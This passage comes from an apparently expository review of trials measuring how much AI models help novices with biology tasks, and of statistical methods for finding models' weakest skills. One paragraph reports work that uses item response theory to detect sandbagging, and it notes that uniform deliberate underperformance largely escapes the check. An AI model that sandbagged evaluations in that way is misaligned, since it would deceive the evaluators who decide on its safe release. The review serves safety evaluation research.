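| RNA quantification (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed the core sequence. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI having cut the rate to about a quarter or having more than doubled it.

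The clearest sign of a benefit came from cell culture, where 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. This difference was just short of statistical significance (*P* = 0.059). Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 80% and 63%, a statistically significant difference. But this comparison excludes people after randomisation, and with several tasks and two ways of counting participants, one significant result is not very surprising. The AI group also succeeded in cell culture about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. The researchers found no such difference for the other tasks.

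Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues added an unplanned analysis. They fitted one statistical model to all five tasks, which allowed for differences in ability between participants and used the results for each task to inform the estimates for the others. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model's assumptions hold. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was 86% for the typical task and 78% for the core sequence.

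The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people in each group completed each one. The AI group was ahead at every step except the final step of molecular cloning.

Completing all three core tasks in this trial is not quite end-to-end success, because participants worked on the tasks separately and did not have to carry the result of one into the next. The researchers also provided the laboratory and materials, and simplified some of the tasks. Hong and colleagues caution that the results do not show that anyone in the trial could set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project.

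### How a null result and small gains can both hold

It may seem odd that a group could be ahead almost everywhere and still finish level or slightly behind. Part of the explanation is where the AI group gained. Its largest lead in percentage points was in cell culture, which more than half of the internet group managed anyway. Participants had to pass cell culture before they could attempt virus production. Of those who passed it, about 21% of the internet group and 26% of the AI group went on to succeed at virus production. Molecular cloning had lower success rates than that, 18% and 16%, which makes it the weakest step of the core sequence in both groups, and there the AI group had no lead in completions. (These rates also reflect which tasks participants chose to spend time on, and how late the researchers released each one.)

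By the product rule, raising the success rate in cell culture from 55% to 69% raises the completion rate of the whole sequence by a quarter, if nothing else changes. Five people in the internet group completed the sequence, so a quarter more would be about one more person. Even that may be an overestimate, because people who pass an early task only with help may be less likely than the others to pass the later ones.

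Chance can easily hide an effect of one or two extra completions. If AI raised the completion rate by a third, roughly what the statistical model estimated, the AI group in a trial of this size would still have fewer completions than the internet group about a quarter of the time.

A trial's power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people in each group would have given them 90% power to detect that difference. But only nine of the 153 people they recruited finished, and the completion rate in the internet group, which worked without AI, was 6.6%. At that rate, the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would mean a rise to about 12%. By the standard approximation, detecting that rise with 90% power would take more than 400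 people in each group.

Other experts had also expected more completions. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12% would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were the furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%, while superforecasters, who have a strong record of accurate predictions, expected 8% and 16%. The virologists know this kind of work best, yet they greatly overestimated how many novices could do it, so evaluators should be cautious about relying on experts to name a bottleneck.

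The AI group's lead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps aren't independent. The same people took part in every task, and anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so a few able or persistent participants can put their group ahead at many steps at once. A separate analysis of how far each person got in each task, which doesn't treat the steps as independent, put the probability that AI helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The count also depends on which steps the researchers choose. On the intermediate milestones they had registered in advance, the AI group was slightly behind in virus production.

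Success was correlated across tasks as well. Everyone who passed virus production had already passed cell culture. If success at cloning had been unrelated to success at virus production, about two people in each group would have completed all three tasks, but five and four did. Active Site explains the low overall rate as the product of the rates for the three tasks. That is roughly right, but multiplying the rates predicts even fewer completions than there were.

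The trial is good evidence against an effect as large as the experts expected. It can't distinguish a modest benefit from none.

### Larger gains at the computer

A trial published in the same month found a much larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. They worked entirely on a computer (*in silico*) on tasks from eight sets of questions and exercises, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

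Ten participants had no background in science or engineering. They alternated between working with AI and without it, in a fixed order. The other 47 could program, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them to one condition, so only this part of the comparison is randomised.

Participants without AI were right about 5% of the time, and participants with AI more than 17% of the time. The odds ratio was 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The paper wrongly describes this as being 4.16 times more accurate, and Chan and colleagues repeat the phrase. Odds are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, so a 5% success rate means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives a success rate of about 18%, roughly three and a half times the original rate.

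The gap between an odds ratio and a ratio of success rates widens as the starting success rate rises. An odds ratio of 4.16 would raise a success rate of 50% to 81%, which is only 1.6 times as high. Active Site's 1.42 is a ratio of success rates, so comparing it directly with 4.16 exaggerates the difference between the trials. The difference is still large after converting 4.16 to a ratio of success rates.

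Novices with AI also scored higher than experts on three of the four tests with expert results. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems, novices with AI scored 28%, experts 22% and novices without AI 5%. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't show that the novices had acquired an expert's skill. Overall, participants with AI still got more than four out of five answers wrong. They were also overconfident, since they were right only about 45% of the time when they reported being completely certain (compared with 35% for those without AI).

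AI made no clear difference on one of the eight sets, a long virology exercise where participants scored 53% with AI and 58% without. The researchers had given everyone the main scientific paper on the subject, and they suggest that participants therefore only had to interpret it, not search the literature. In effect, they supplied the literature search component to both groups, as in an ablation, and the uplift disappeared. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

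### Ten people at Los Alamos

A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, shows how much a small trial's result can depend on which outcome is measured. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a common three-day procedure with harmless materials. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1.

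| Endpoint | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the result | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

AI seems to have tripled the success rate on the first endpoint, but the groups differ by only one person on the other two. Even the difference in first attempts is weak evidence, because splitting the same ten people at random would produce a difference at least that large in favour of AI about a quarter of the time. The researchers also offered brief expert help to participants who got stuck, which probably made the groups' results more alike.

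Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, because a task that the control group finds easy can't reveal uplift. But Active Site used such a task, and so few people succeeded that the trial had little statistical power. A very hard task works well if AI helps a great deal, since a few successes in one group and none in the other would stand out, but it is poorly suited to detecting modest help.

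Their other proposals deal with this better. They want researchers to divide the procedure into segments that participants can attempt even after failing the one before, as Phuong and colleagues did when they started agents from prepared milestones, so that every participant provides evidence about every segment. They also argue that researchers should record the number and kind of mistakes people make and worry less about statistical significance. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, for example, the model often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. Researchers can learn from such observations why a model fails to help, but to measure how much difference its help makes, they have to compare sufficiently large groups.

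### Was hands-on skill the limiting component?

AI helped people far more at the computer than in the laboratory. Novices may now be able to get the knowledge they need from a model, but be held back by their lack of practical skill. Chan and colleagues see physical execution as a substantial remaining barrier. Working scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

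Practical skill of this kind is often called tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down because it comes from experience, judgement or muscle memory. Active Site's trial provides some evidence that it matters. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos can show a technique rather than only describe it. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group also became less confident that the models were helping, while the internet group became more confident that the models would have helped them.

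However, the results for individual tasks don't fit this account well. If the models had supplied the knowledge and left only the hands-on work undone, AI should have helped more with cloning, which involves more work at a computer, than with cell culture. But the AI group had its largest lead in cell culture, and had no more completions than the internet group in cloning. Experts had also expected cell culture to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge, yet 55% of the internet group succeeded at it.

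Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the cloning task in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a SecureBio and RAND reanalysis of the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. The task begins with planning decisions that require no laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as having chosen correctly. The notebooks showed that many of them had also requested wrong items and had then used those.

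According to the new count, the 77 members of the AI group fall into four groups:

| Outcome in molecular cloning, AI group | Participants |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used an unworkable plan in their last attempt | 31 |
| Had a workable plan but did not succeed in the laboratory | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Nearly twice as many people had a faulty plan as had a workable plan but failed. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 41% succeeded, whereas the original count implied 21%. The transcripts showed that the models had often given incorrect advice, so Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that practical skill was not the only barrier.

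Their figure of 41% probably overestimates how well the whole group would have done with good plans. People who planned correctly despite poor advice may also have been better in the laboratory, and, as the reanalysis acknowledges, some of those with faulty plans might have failed there anyway. Still, the notebooks do not support the original reading, which attributed nearly all the failures after the planning stage to hands-on work. Researchers identified a different weakest step when they looked more closely at one part of the task.

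Researchers disagree about how hard tacit knowledge is to acquire. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also at SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the term groups together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner needs days to learn basic manual techniques with supervision and weeks without it. Learning to run a procedure reliably and recognise common failures takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. They consider only expert judgement a serious barrier, and warn against relying on inexperience for security.

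As evidence, Jia and colleagues point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that thousands of students, some still at school, enter an annual contest in engineering biological systems. But most of these people had teachers. After eight weeks, more than nine in ten of Active Site's participants, who had no teachers, had not completed the core tasks. The trial supports Jia and colleagues on cell culture, which a majority learned by themselves, but it doesn't show that the other skills can be learned as quickly.

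None of these studies can show whether hands-on skill is the limiting step. Active Site randomised access to AI, not practical ability, so its trial measured what AI adds to novices' existing skill rather than what more skill would add. Comparing this trial with the computer-based one doesn't help much, because the tasks, participants and endpoints differed. Chan and colleagues advise against directly comparing estimates from such different studies. They want future trials to separately measure finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure.

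### Older models and inexperienced users

The models in Active Site's trial are well over a year old. Participants spent most of their time working with systems such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4, and GPT-5 arrived only on day 28 of 39. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes in the transcripts and handle badly written questions better. They suggest that a new trial could find greater uplift. That is reasonable, but better answers to old questions don't guarantee better laboratory results, and 17 people in the AI group failed at cloning even with a workable plan.

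Forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues were more cautious. After learning the results, they predicted that 7% of an AI group would complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They had earlier overestimated the effect and may have overcorrected. Parry and colleagues note that AI has outpaced most forecasters' short-term expectations on benchmarks.

A later trial did compare newer and older models, though in AI research rather than biology. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of working time to make a model-training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The control group also had AI, so the figure measures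 the gain from one generation of models to the next, not the gain over having no AI. The result shows that an uplift estimate can go out of date quickly for a task done entirely at a computer, but it provides no evidence about hands-on work.

The participants' inexperience with AI could also have reduced the measured effect. Some members of Active Site's AI group hardly used the models, and 40% never uploaded an image, which could have shown the models what they were looking at. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often scored higher than novices working with them. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, models alone scored 61% and novices using them scored 42%. The novices evidently either didn't get all they could from the models or overruled good answers.

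Against this explanation, Hong and colleagues found that participants who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. But how much each participant used AI wasn't randomised. Those who were struggling may have asked it more questions, which would hide any benefit of using it.

Whether participants' poor use of the model is a flaw in the trial depends on whom the trial is meant to represent. If the threat model is an ordinary novice with a chatbot, clumsy questions and misplaced trust are part of what researchers want to measure. If it is a determined person with many months to practise, a trial with four hours of training will understate the help that person could get. In reflections published by METR, one of the trial's senior authors writes that such a trial measures the model's ability combined with the participants' ability to use it, and that other people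 may take months to build tools that make a model more useful. He considers it unknown whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect outside the laboratory.

He also explains why newer results are slow to arrive. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. A company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, so a trial this long can't directly inform the release decision. He proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies rely on in between.

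### Does help to experts matter more?

Active Site's trial, the Los Alamos pilot and the computer-based trial all tested novices, which some biosecurity commentators think is the wrong group. People with training know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so they should be able to benefit from an improved model before novices can. These commentators argue that people with partial expertise may get dangerous help long before a trial detects uplift in novices. They add that past attackers were often not beginners. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate training in science, and the FBI concluded that an American biodefence researcher had sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

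Chan and colleagues think people with basic university training may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers. Specialists in a neighbouring field might use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Specialists in the field itself would mostly gain speed and help with troubleshooting, since they already have the basic competence. A state programme might gain little in relative terms, but a small improvement could matter more because it also has staff, equipment and data.

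If this is right, AI could substantially help people who lack only one of the necessary skills even if a trial finds no measurable benefit for novices, because help with one step adds more when a person can already do the others.

The main argument for testing novices is that they outnumber experts. Suppose that 1,000 novices and one expert all intended the same harm. Raising each novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2% would add one expected success, as much as raising the expert's chance from 0% to 100%. But nobody knows how many people in either group intend such harm, and an expert's success might do more damage. The dispute is therefore partly about threat models, which uplift trials can't settle.

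Better evidence about experts would still help, but it is harder to get. METR's author notes that expert teams are difficult to recruit, that success is harder to define in new research than in an established procedure, and that research with potentially dangerous applications needs closer oversight. Experts also vary more than novices. A group of 20 could include both a recent graduate and someone with decades of practice, and with so few people, chance might put most of the experienced ones in one arm of the trial.

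In a crossover trial, each expert would complete one task with AI and a comparable task without it, and half of them would start with AI. Researchers could then compare each expert's results with and without AI, which removes most of the problem of unequal groups. Zhang and colleagues' ten non-scientists similarly switched between the two conditions from task to task. But the tasks have to be equally hard, and what participants learn from AI during the first task may help them with the second. Researchers would then underestimate how much AI helped the participants who started with it.

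## Inferring underlying skills from patterns in test scores

Ablations and uplift trials need new experiments, and the largest laboratory trial took more than a year. But benchmark scores already exist for hundreds of AI models. Psychologists have long inferred people's abilities from tables of test scores, and several research groups have applied the same statistical methods to AI. If this worked well enough, an evaluator could identify a model's weakest skill from already published results.

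### Factor analysis

Factor analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. The aim is to find a few unobserved abilities, called latent factors, that would explain why scores on some tests rise and fall together. Suppose that four imaginary models take four harmless tests:

| Model | Crosswords | Anagrams | Sums | Train timetables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 69 | 55 | 70 | 60 |
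| B | 67 | 57 | 51 | 49 |
| C | 52 | 45 | 69 | 52 |
| D | 53 | 43 | 50 | 40 |

Models A and B do well at crosswords and anagrams, while A and C do well at sums. Two abilities, one with words and one with numbers, would explain this pattern. Reading a timetable seems to require both, since A does best at it and D does worst.

In factor analysis, each score is a sum:

score = test average + (loading₁ × factor₁) + (loading₂ × factor₂) + error

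A loading is the number of points a score gains when the factor rises by one unit. The error is the part of the score that the factors don't explain. In this example, the timetables test has an average score of 50, a loading of 3 on word skill and 6 on number skill. Model B has a word skill of +1 and a number skill of −1, which gives 50 + 3 − 6 = 47, and an error of +2 brings its score to 49. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (*AI Cartography*, 2026) write the equation for many tests at once as *y* = *ν* + *Λη* + *ε*, where *ν* contains the averages, *Λ* the loadings, *η* the factors and *ε* the errors.

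An analyst has only the table of scores and must estimate everything else from it, which requires scores from far more than four models. Researchers name each factor by looking at which tests have high loadings on it, so "word skill" would be their interpretation. They usually also report the share of variance explained, which is how much of the variation in models' scores the factors account for.

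### Item response theory

Item response theory deals with single questions instead of total scores. In the common two-parameter version, the chance that a model with ability *θ* gets a question right is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *b* is the question's difficulty, the ability at which a solver has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, *a*, determines how sharply that chance rises with ability around *b*.

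A spelling test might include the word "rhythm", with a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2. Solvers with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 spell it correctly 12%, 50% and 88% of the time. Another word has the same difficulty, but its recording is so poor that its discrimination is only 0.5. The same solvers spell that word correctly 38%, 50% and 62% of the time, so a correct answer is much weaker evidence of good spelling.

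An analyst estimates the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties and discriminations together from a table of right and wrong answers. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues point out in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) that the estimated abilities are on a common scale even if the models answered different questions. Percentages of correct answers aren't, because one model may have had easier questions than another.

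With only one ability per solver, this formula can rank models but not identify a missing skill. It can still flag an odd set of answers, such as those of someone who misspells easy words but gets hard ones right, because no value of *θ* fits them well. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used such mismatches to look for sandbagging. They instructed models to be as cautious as possible on a test of harmful requests, and set the check to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models. It flagged at least 80% of runs in which the instruction applied to only some of the questions. When the instruction applied to every question, it flagged only 35% of runs, because a uniformly cautious model looks like an ordinary model with a different ability.

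A model that lacks one skill will fail some questions that seem easy for its overall level, so a real weakness could look much like selective sandbagging. An evaluator looking for a bottleneck therefore can't assume that a model flagged for this pattern is sandbagging.

### How many abilities do AI models have?

Researchers who have applied these methods to AI disagree about the number of factors. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension (33% of the variance), language modelling, meaning predicting the next piece of a text (31%), and reasoning (17%). Together the three explained 82% of the variance, which differs from the sum of these figures because of rounding.

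Burnell and colleagues describe the statistical fit as somewhat poor and advise caution because of the small sample. The analysis scored 0.70 on one common measure of fit, where researchers usually want about 0.95. A second analysis, using a method better suited to small samples, led to the same three labels.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found only one factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. This factor explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76, where 1 would mean that the factor fully determined the score. The paper calls it a general capability factor, by analogy with the general factor that psychologists find in human intelligence tests.

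These results conflict less than they seem to, because a general ability can coexist with narrower ones. Burnell and colleagues' three factors were correlated, most strongly comprehension and reasoning (0.51), so the models they tested also tended to be good or bad at many things. Hardy and colleagues compared six structures on more than 4,000 entries in a public leaderboard with six benchmarks. They preferred a structure with one general factor and a smaller, separate factor for each benchmark. The separate factors are less certain, because flexible structures still fitted well after the researchers randomly shuffled questions between benchmarks.

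The rest of the disagreement may come from the choice of tests and models. Four of Burnell and colleagues' tasks directly tested language modelling and largely defined that factor, so a collection without such tasks could not have produced it. Only eight of their 29 models had been trained to follow instructions (instruction tuning). Those eight tended to do better on reasoning and worse on language modelling, which would have helped to separate the two factors. This difference disappears if every model in a study has had that training, as may be the case in later studies.

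In a note on the limits of factor analysis, the ADeLe Team, a group that works on an alternative method, likewise blames changing populations of models and narrow sets of benchmarks for most of the conflict. The team adds a third count from a 2025 analysis, in which the research organisation Epoch AI found two abilities using mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. The number of factors therefore depends on which models and tests are analysed, so an evaluator can't take it as the number of skills that AI has.

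In one of Haznitrama and colleagues' additional tests, models had to complete visual patterns. Scores on it were almost unrelated to the models' average on standard benchmarks (a correlation of 0.09). At most ten models took the test, so the figure is very imprecise, but adding a suitable test may still reveal a skill that ten benchmarks fail to separate.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied behaviour rather than skill, using eight safety benchmarks that test whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless requests that look harmful, and tell the truth. Among the 134 models with complete results, one factor explained 47% of the variance in the estimated abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers labelled the three factors "refusal strictness", "truthfulness" and "contextual harm". They caution that these names summarise the loadings and are not necessarily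 validated, and that the data don't clearly show whether there are two factors or three.

None of the three factors is a dangerous skill. A model that refuses every question about a hazardous subject could have expert knowledge of it or none. Averaging the benchmark scores would also be misleading, because models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones.

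### What a general factor hides

An analyst can tell word skill from number skill in the table of puzzle scores because models B and C each have one without the other. If those models didn't exist and the two skills always rose together, timetable scores would follow 50 + 9*g*, where *g* is the common level of both skills. The analyst would find a single factor with a loading of 9, and couldn't tell whether timetables require word skill, number skill or both.

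That wouldn't matter as long as new models kept improving at both. But if the next model improved by one unit at words and not at all at numbers, its timetable score would rise by 3 points instead of the 9 that the general factor predicts. If timetables strictly required both skills, the score might not rise at all. The analyst would have had no warning that number skill could limit a model's score.

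Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, report a real case close to this. MMLU is a widely used test with 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Across 1,000 AI models, ability in science, technology, engineering and mathematics correlated with ability in the other subjects at 0.965. Yet a statistical model with two abilities was better than a model with one at predicting answers that the researchers had held back. By their calculation, someone who chose the 50 best AI models by overall score for work that needs a lot of reasoning would miss about 22% of the models that do best on the science and mathematics questions.

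So two abilities can be distinct even at 0.965. But Paquin and Jain needed about 14 million answers to separate them, and they divided the questions by subject in advance instead of inferring the division from the answers. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have far less data.

A skill that every model lacks is even harder to detect. As the ADeLe Team explains, factor analysis uses only differences between models, so an ability that nearly all or nearly none of them have will not appear as a factor. An obstacle that stops every current model is the kind of bottleneck evaluators most want to know about, but it produces a column of zeros, which factor analysis cannot use. Before April 2026, a table of completed attacks on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, would have had such a column. Item response theory has the same limitation, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed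 questions on which all their models scored alike before fitting any statistical model.

### Is the general factor mostly size?

Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so model size might explain much of the general factor. In Hardy and colleagues' data, the general factor rose strongly and consistently with the number of parameters. Most of the benchmark-specific factors hardly changed with size once the researchers controlled for differences in training and in who submitted the model.

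A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A central objection to ordinary factor analysis in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) is that model size predicts performance so well that the dominant factor largely reflects parameter count. In Kearns's alternative, size influences a set of capabilities, which then produce the scores, with some measurement error. This fitted a large set of leaderboard results better than ordinary factor analysis did, and the dominant factor disappeared.

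Accounting for model size makes the remaining differences easier to study, but researchers need to know each model's size, which OpenAI has not disclosed for models such as GPT-4o and o1. A larger model presumably succeeds more often because it is better at many separate skills, and its parameter count can't show which of them a task requires.

Differences in training are more useful for that, because they can move skills in opposite directions. Hardy and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions scored much higher on the factor specific to an instruction-following benchmark, but lower on the one specific to MuSR, a test of loosely structured reasoning. The second effect was much less consistent. The researchers didn't train the models themselves, so other differences between the models may have contributed.

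A large leaderboard also provides less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would, because many of its entries are modified copies of a few original models. Of Paquin and Jain's 1,000 models, 869 were distinct, and these came from only 50 combinations of model family and size. If skills rise together within a few families, that may reflect how a few companies train their models more than any necessary link between the skills.

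A strong general factor can still help with prediction. If dangerous skills have always risen with ordinary benchmark scores, an evaluator can use those scores, which cost less to obtain, to roughly estimate how a model would score on tests of dangerous skills, as in a relative capability assessment. The estimate can be wrong for a model with one unusual strength.

### Starting from what each task demands

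Researchers can also decide in advance which abilities to measure, instead of extracting them from the scores. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) does this with a collection of questions called ADeLe (annotated demand levels), each rated on 18 scales. Eleven scales are for general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five are for fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. Ratings run from 0, for no demand, to "5 or more".

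A question's ratings together form its demand profile. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which uses the same scales, describes this profile as the requirements a fully competent solver must meet to answer correctly. For example, one well-known puzzle asks where a girl will look for her marble after someone moved it while she was away. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with numbers.

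Rating thousands of questions by hand would take too long, so the researchers had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, using a written description of every level and three examples of each. Five people also rated a sample and discussed their disagreements. The ratings they agreed on had an average correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4o's.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues select the questions on which no other demand is rated higher than the one being measured. They fit a curve to the model's success rate at each level of that demand and define the ability as the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and correctly answered 62% of the questions selected for that scale. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower that percentage to below 40%, but the ability would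 still be 4.3 because the success rate at each level would not change.

The calculation uses no data from other AI models, so a weakness that all models share would still appear as a low ability if the collection contains questions at suitable levels. Factor analysis can't detect such a weakness. The abilities are also named from the start, so nobody has to interpret factor loadings afterwards.

The scale for time rates a task's length separately from its difficulty. A model is less likely to get ten simple sums all right than one, even though the ten require no better arithmetic. Separate ratings let Zhou and colleagues partly distinguish a model that lacks a skill from one that makes occasional mistakes over a long task, which AISI couldn't do for GLM-5.2.

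Zhou and colleagues use an example with four unnamed abilities to show how an evaluator might use the profiles. A model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The second ability is two levels short, so they predict failure and name that ability as the reason. Raising it to 4 would remove the shortfall, but the model would still have only about an even chance of meeting that demand, because a model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

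They call this a causal explanation, but it is better treated as a hypothesis, because nobody raised the ability and retested the model on the question. Testing it would take an intervention such as an ablation.

### How well do the demand profiles predict success?

To test the ratings, the researchers trained a separate program for each of 15 AI models to predict which questions the model would get right. They then compared questions the model solved with questions it failed, and measured how often the program had given the solved question the higher chance of success. Random guessing would score 50%. The programs scored 84% on average for familiar kinds of task, 81% for tasks absent from their training and 75% for new benchmarks.

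The predictions on new benchmarks were better than those of two rival methods that used the text of the questions directly. But much of the success didn't depend on identifying skills. Programs based only on how unusual a question was, how long it would take and how easy it was to guess achieved 74% on familiar tasks. So a good prediction doesn't prove that the profile has identified the right weakness.

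Correlated ratings are a further problem. Questions that require hard logic often require abstraction too, and two pairs of scales correlated at more than 0.8. If a question is rated 4 on two scales and no higher on any other, the researchers count it towards both abilities, so a model that fails it only because of poor logic will seem slightly worse at both. Correlated demands can therefore hide a bottleneck in this method, as correlated abilities do in factor analysis, but evaluators could reduce the problem by writing questions that need only one of the two abilities.

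The method also assumes that a rater can tell from a question what it demands. To identify the missing skill, the rater has to recognise what makes the question hard. Paquin and Jain tried to predict how hard MMLU questions are with a program that read each question and its answer options, and its predictions explained only about 13% of the variation in difficulty. Their program was much simpler than GPT-4o with detailed instructions, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

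The first version of ADeLe contained only written questions, and few of its tasks required a system to act, observe the result and adapt, as an agent does in a cyber range. The most capable model that Zhou and colleagues tested was OpenAI's o1.

### Can strength in one skill make up for weakness in another?

When the researchers predict failure because one of four abilities is too low, they assume that the others can't make up for it. Abilities are *non-compensatory* when lacking one causes failure however strong the others are, and *compensatory* when one can substitute for another. Zhou and colleagues' example of compensatory abilities is recognising a person by face or by voice. In the dark, being able to recognise the voice makes up for not seeing the face.

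Ordinary factor analysis is compensatory, because it adds the factors together. In the puzzle example, a model with a number skill of −1 could reach any timetable score if its word skill were high enough. The equation cannot represent a skill that a solver can't do without, so an evaluator who relies on it has partly assumed that there is no bottleneck.

In 1980 the psychologist Susan Whitely, who later published as Susan Embretson, proposed an alternative, a statistical model in which a test question has several components and the solver must succeed at all of them. Each component has its own difficulty and draws on its own ability. The chance of answering correctly is the product of the chances of succeeding at each component, as in the product rule for chains of steps, but each chance now depends on the solver.

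A small calculation shows how much the choice matters. Let *S*(*x*) be 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), the S-shaped curve from item response theory. For a timetable question, a compensatory formula might be *S*(word skill + number skill). A non-compensatory one might be *S*(word skill + 1) × *S*(number skill + 1), where the +1 terms make both components fairly easy.

| Solver | Word skill | Number skill | Compensatory | Non-compensatory |
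|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1 | 1 | 88% | 78% |
| Lopsided | 3 | −1 | 88% | 49% |
| Lopsided, better at words | 5 | −1 | 98% | 50% |
| Lopsided, better at numbers | 3 | 1 | 98% | 86% |

Under the compensatory formula, the lopsided solver does as well as the balanced one and gains equally from improving either skill. Under the non-compensatory formula, number skill limits the lopsided solver. Two more units of word skill add one percentage point, while two more units of number skill add 37.

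To find out which formula describes a real test, researchers need solvers who are stronger in one skill than the other. If everyone's two skills are equal, both formulas give success rates that rise smoothly with overall ability, and a modest change to the difficulties would make the formulas hard to tell apart. A dominant general factor therefore hides which skill is missing and also makes it difficult to learn whether a missing skill would matter.

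In Whitely's approach, a given solver's success at one step doesn't make success at the others more likely. The steps will still be correlated across a group if people who are good at one tend to be good at the others. So an evaluator can't conclude from correlated results across many AI models that the steps depend on each other within a single attempt.

Zhou and colleagues provide a little evidence on how skills combine. For each question, they calculated a model's chance of meeting each of the 18 demands separately, added a term for guessing, and averaged the 19 numbers in three ways. An ordinary average is the most compensatory, since a high number offsets a low one. A geometric average (the 19th root of the product) penalises a low number more. The third average, which falls between these two, predicted best, scoring 76% on the same measure as before, against 74% for each of the others.

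This might mean that the skills partly make up for one another, but the differences are small. For GPT-4o and o1, the geometric average did better than the ordinary average, but for the weakest models it often did worse. One low probability also lowers the geometric average much less than it lowers Whitely's product. If a model had a 1% chance of meeting one demand and the other 18 terms were all 1, the product would be 1% but the geometric average would be 78%. The comparison therefore didn't include a formula in which lacking one skill is enough to make a model fail.

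Psychologists have developed many related methods. Some start from a table of which questions require which skills, then estimate each person's skill profile. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues wrote that researchers had not yet applied most of the advanced methods to AI.

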